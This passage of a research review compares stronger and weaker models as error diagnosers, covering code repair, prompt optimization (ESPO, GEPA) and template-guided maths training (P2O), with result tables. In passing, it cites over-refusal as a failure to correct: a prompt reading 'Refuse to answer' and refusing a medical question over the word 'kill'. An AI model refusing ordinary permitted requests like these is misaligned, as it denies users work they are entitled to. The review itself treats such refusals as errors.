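2. A computer runs them on the problem's tests. If none passes, each program gets an error message or an example of an input that produced the wrong output.
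3. A feedback model reads the problem, the program and the error message, and explains what went wrong.
4. The student reads all of this and writes a new program.

The models were Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long out of date. The problems came from HumanEval, which contains short Python exercises, and APPS, which ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems.

When GPT-4 explained its own failures, repairing programs worked little better than writing the same number from scratch, and sometimes worse. A varied set of first attempts helped more than repeated repairs of the same few. On APPS, ten programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 new programs, while two programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 new programs.

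Olausson and colleagues then used a stronger model for step 3. On APPS, GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures, and GPT-3.5 explained Code Llama's. On HumanEval, both explained Code Llama's failures. In every pairing and at every budget, the weaker model solved more problems with the stronger model's explanations than with its own explanations or with fresh attempts. Code Llama gained more from GPT-4's explanations than from GPT-3.5's.

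The weaker and stronger feedback models read the same programs and error messages, so the difference came from the model, not the evidence. But better diagnosis may not explain it. GPT-4 could solve many problems that GPT-3.5 couldn't, so its explanation may have helped by describing a method that works, whether or not it identified the fault in the student's program. The main comparison also counts only programs, so the stronger model's explanations don't add to the total.

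No model stronger than GPT-4 was available in 2023, so 16 human programmers explained the errors in 40 of its failed programs instead. Two people worked on each program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The table shows the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's own explanation | A programmer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
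| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues also read the explanations and found 32 of GPT-4's 80 obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. This could explain nearly all of the difference. If only explanations that looked accurate had led to working repairs, the success rate for repairs based on those explanations would have been about 56 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for the programmers. The programmers' advantage would then come from being right more often, not from explaining things better. This calculation is rough, because the accuracy check was quick and a correct repair can follow a wrong explanation, as it did in the gift-bag problem.

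Almost half of the repairs still failed with better explanations. On competition problems, about six in seven failed even with a programmer's help, so GPT-4 often couldn't write a working program after someone had told it what was wrong.

### A weaker reflector for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change in *ESPO*, replacing a capable reflector with a weaker one. Their optimizer, ESPO, is a variant of GEPA. GEPA's reflector reads a few errors at a time, while ESPO's reads every error on 70 training questions and sorts them into three to seven patterns, each with a cause and a suggested fix. ESPO then writes new prompts in four ways. A program repeatedly redraws the validation questions and picks the prompt that wins most often.

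Some of the diagnoses are specific. On a tweet-sentiment task, the reflector noted that the student had labelled factual sports reports as positive because they contained words such as "wins" and "legend". This is the same kind of error as refusing a medical question because it contains "kill". The suggested rule was to treat factual reporting as neutral whatever words it uses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the student and the reflector in the main experiment. Liu and colleagues then replaced the reflector with Qwen2.5-32B, an older and smaller open model, and kept Sonnet as the student. The table shows Sonnet's accuracy in percent on 500 test questions per task, except for PUPA, where the score measures how closely the response matches a reference.

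| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA, Sonnet reflects | GEPA, Qwen reflects | ESPO, Sonnet reflects | ESPO, Qwen reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 37.6 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.2 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 94.5 | 86.2 |
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 96.8 | 86.4 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 44.0 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| ScoNe (logical inference) | 49.0 | 85.0 | 74.6 | 89.4 | 81.4 |
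| HoVer | 48.0 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 54.6 |
| PUPA | 1.6 | 58.8 | 51.4 | 60.0 | 55.2 |
| Average | 31.1 | 70.9 | 63.5 | 74.7 | 67.8 |

With the weaker reflector, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 10.4 points on every task with both optimizers, but the average improvement over the starting prompts was still more than four-fifths as large. By that measure, a strong reflector seems helpful but far from essential.

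However, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose bad starting prompts, which made the weaker reflector look better than it was. The prompt for PUPA was "Refuse to answer", and the one for tweets told the model to lean towards "negative". A reflector needs very little insight to see that an instruction to refuse should be removed.

A separate experiment gives a better baseline. With prompts of the kind a competent practitioner might draft, Sonnet averaged 62.6 percent before any optimization. GEPA's final prompts beat that baseline by 8.3 points with Sonnet as the reflector and by 0.9 points with Qwen. For ESPO, the gains were 12.1 and 5.2 points. Qwen could bring a bad prompt up to about the level of one written by a competent person, but it found less than half of the further improvement that Sonnet found. Liu and colleagues didn't run Qwen from the better starting prompts, which would have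 tested this directly.

The swap also changed two things at once. Sonnet is more capable than Qwen, and it was diagnosing its own errors, while Qwen was diagnosing another model's. Self-knowledge could explain some of Sonnet's advantage, but greater ability is the more likely explanation because self-knowledge had only a small effect in other experiments. The result also doesn't show that Sonnet's diagnoses were more accurate. The reflector both explains the errors and writes the new prompts, and Sonnet may simply write better prompts. This is a serious possibility because false answer keys made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a prompt optimizer.

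### Better templates, but a worse student

A diagnosis can also shape a student's training without appearing in its final prompt. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to teach small Qwen3 models maths by reinforcement learning.

P2O addresses a weakness of the usual method, which compares the student's six attempts at a question with each other. If all six fail, none is better than the others, so the student learns nothing from the question. P2O therefore collects the questions that the student got right at most once in six attempts. GEPA's reflector reads some of these failures and writes templates, which are instructions to add to a question. The student retries the hard questions with the templates, then trains on those attempts as if it had seen only the bare question. After training, it answers questions without templates.

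Lu and colleagues compared two reflectors: the student itself, as it was before reinforcement learning, and Kimi-K2, a much larger model. They examined the first set of templates that each reflector wrote for a student with 4 billion parameters, based on the same hard questions.

| Measure | Student reflects | Kimi-K2 reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the templates on hard development questions | 16.2% | 24.4% |
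| Accuracy of the best template | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the trained student on six maths tests, without templates | 64.2% | 57.9% |

Kimi-K2 wrote clearly better templates, but the student trained with its help finished 6.3 points lower. Lu and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2's templates drew out reasoning that the student couldn't yet produce alone. Without the template, the student assigns such a solution a very low probability, and training on it transfers only part of the benefit. The student solved fewer hard questions with its own templates, but the reasoning in those solutions was closer to how it already reasoned.

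One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The problem is to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without a template, the student put three spheres on a plane with the fourth on top and answered 1 + √2. It then received a template that contained a hint to consider regular polyhedra and a ratio, √(3/8), for the distance from a tetrahedron's centre to its corners. With the template, the student reached the correct answer, 1 + √6/2, but its solution introduces the fact it needed with the phrase "From the template". Training a student on this solution without the template teaches it to cite a text it can't see. Either reflector could write such a template, though a model that knows more facts would probably do so more often.

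One test of the hypothesis would be to calculate the probability the student assigns to each successful solution once the template is removed. If the hypothesis is right, solutions prompted by Kimi-K2 should be less probable. Another test would be to train two copies of the student on equal numbers of correct solutions to the same questions, giving one copy probable solutions and the other improbable ones. The copy trained on probable solutions should improve more, regardless of who wrote the templates.

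P2O already calculates these probabilities. Its full version uses a mask to skip any word whose probability changes too much when the template is removed. The 6.3-point gap comes from a version without the mask. With the mask, the gap was 4.5 points, which fits the hypothesis. On another set of training questions, however, the mask helped the self-taught student and hurt the one taught by Kimi-K2.

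The table gives the results of the full version in all six settings, again as average accuracy in percent on the six maths tests.

| Student and training questions | No templates | Student reflects | Kimi-K2 reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 5,000 from DeepMath | 54.8 | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, 5,000 from DeepScaler | 60.5 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 10,000 from DeepMath | 54.5 | 60.6 | 60.3 |
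| Qwen3-4B, 10,000 from DeepScaler | 55.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, 5,000 from DeepMath | 59.2 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 5,000 from DeepScaler | 61.7 | 65.6 | 63.3 |

Self-reflection scored higher in all six comparisons, but four of the gaps are 1.2 points or less, and training runs can easily differ by that much by chance. Without the mask, Kimi-K2 scored higher in one of four comparisons, by 2.8 points. The evidence that a stronger teacher does harm therefore comes mainly from the first row. There is much better evidence that a stronger teacher wasn't needed, since a small model that read its own failures did at least as well in every row. Kimi-K2's templates still gave better results than no templates.

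The first set of templates also can't explain the final scores by itself, because GEPA wrote new ones after each of up to ten rounds of training. The student's reflections helped only when combined with GEPA's search. When the 4-billion-parameter student reflected once on each hard question, without trying out and selecting templates, it scored 50.4 percent on the first set of questions, less than it scored with no templates.

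The teacher's strength made little difference in safety training either. In *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the DoVer group), the student resisted 92.3 percent of disguised harmful requests on one test when GPT-5 wrote the example reflections, and 90.9 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them. Reinforcement learning without any teacher's examples reached 87.9 percent.

### Can better evidence replace a better model?

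A developer who can't use a stronger teacher could instead give the student more information about its errors. ESPO's experiments allow a rough comparison. GEPA's average rose by 2.3 points when Sonnet read all the training errors instead of a few at a time. Using Sonnet instead of Qwen as the reflector added 7.4 points. But more errors of the same kind improve the evidence only modestly, and test results that show exactly how a program failed might help more.

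*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested this on three very small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study used 290 model-problem pairs in which all eight of the model's earlier programs had failed the visible tests. In each condition the model wrote four new programs, and a pair counted as solved if at least one of them passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

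| What the model received besides the problem | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Its failed program and general reminders | 11 |
| Its failed program | 8 |

The general reminders are a placebo. They have the same layout and number of bullet points as the failed tests, but contain nothing about the problem. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the tests' information from the effect of adding text, since the layout of a prompt can affect a model's answers whatever its content. 22 pairs were solved with the failed tests but not with the placebo, and 7 were solved with the placebo but not with the failed tests. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, which suggests that the information in the tests mattered.

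Models solved 26 pairs when they started afresh but only 8 when they saw their own failed code. The prompts with code also told the models that their solution had failed and asked for a different one, so İşcan ran a sixth condition with this instruction and no code. Models solved 23 pairs in that condition, so the instruction wasn't the main problem. They may have stayed too close to their first idea, or the longer prompt may have distracted them. Either explanation would fit PaLM 2's success when it tried again without its wrong step.

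Real test results removed this harm but produced no overall gain. Fresh attempts and the combination of code and tests each solved 20 pairs that the other didn't. The two methods may suit different problems, but two sets of fresh attempts would also differ by chance, and the study doesn't include a second set for comparison.

The advantage over the placebo also disappeared on 60 other pairs, of which three were solved only with the placebo and one only with the real tests. The original results had suggested that evidence helps most when the failed program is nearly right. On pairs where it had already passed at least a third of the visible tests, the models solved 10 more with code and tests together than with fresh attempts. When İşcan had the models write new programs for 69 of these near misses, code and tests led fresh attempts by 6, which could be chance, and led the placebo by 1. A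 more detailed record of what each program had done when it ran also beat its placebo by only 1.

These models are tiny, and the study includes only problems they had already failed eight times. It also includes no written diagnosis, so the models had to work out the cause themselves as they went from the failed tests to a new program. The results therefore show how little a very weak model can do with good evidence. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only one more household task when a program extracted its failed actions. The results don't show how well a stronger model would have used the same tests.

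Olausson's experiment comes closer to an answer because the weaker and stronger models both had the test results, and the stronger one's explanations still worked better. Test results alone evidently didn't make up for the weaker model's lesser ability to interpret them. A correct solution might, since it contains what the student couldn't work out.

To settle this, researchers would need to vary both the diagnosing model and the evidence it sees in the same experiment. In a hypothetical example, a student model repairs 20 of 100 programs using its own diagnoses and 35 using a teacher model's, when the diagnosing model knows only that the program failed. If both models then see a correct solution before diagnosing and the figures become 40 and 42, the teacher adds little beyond what the solution provides. If the figures become 40 and 55, the teacher contributes something that the solution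 doesn't.

### When a teacher is worth using

Feedback from a stronger model or a person helps most when a model can't work out what went wrong but can act on an explanation. This was true of GPT-3.5 when it received GPT-4's feedback, and of GPT-4 when it received the programmers'. Both cases date from 2023, and a current model might need less help with the same problems. It would presumably still need help with problems at the edge of its ability, where its own explanations are most often wrong.

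A teacher adds little when the cause is obvious or when the evidence already contains the remedy. Qwen could identify the fault in a prompt containing an instruction to refuse, and a reflector doesn't need to be very capable if it only has to copy missing department names from the expected answers. DiagEvo, which supplied a probably correct attempt for comparison, also gained little from a larger diagnosing model.

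A strong teacher's help may suit the teacher better than the student. Llama 2 did worse with GPT-4's principles than with none, and P2O's students learned less from templates that had scored higher. In both cases, someone who judged the teacher's advice by reading it or testing it immediately would have chosen wrongly. To find out whether a teacher is worth its cost, a developer should have the student and the teacher diagnose the same errors from the same evidence, and compare the results with fresh attempts on the same budget. If the rules are meant for training, the developer should measure the trained student's score without the teacher's text in its prompt.
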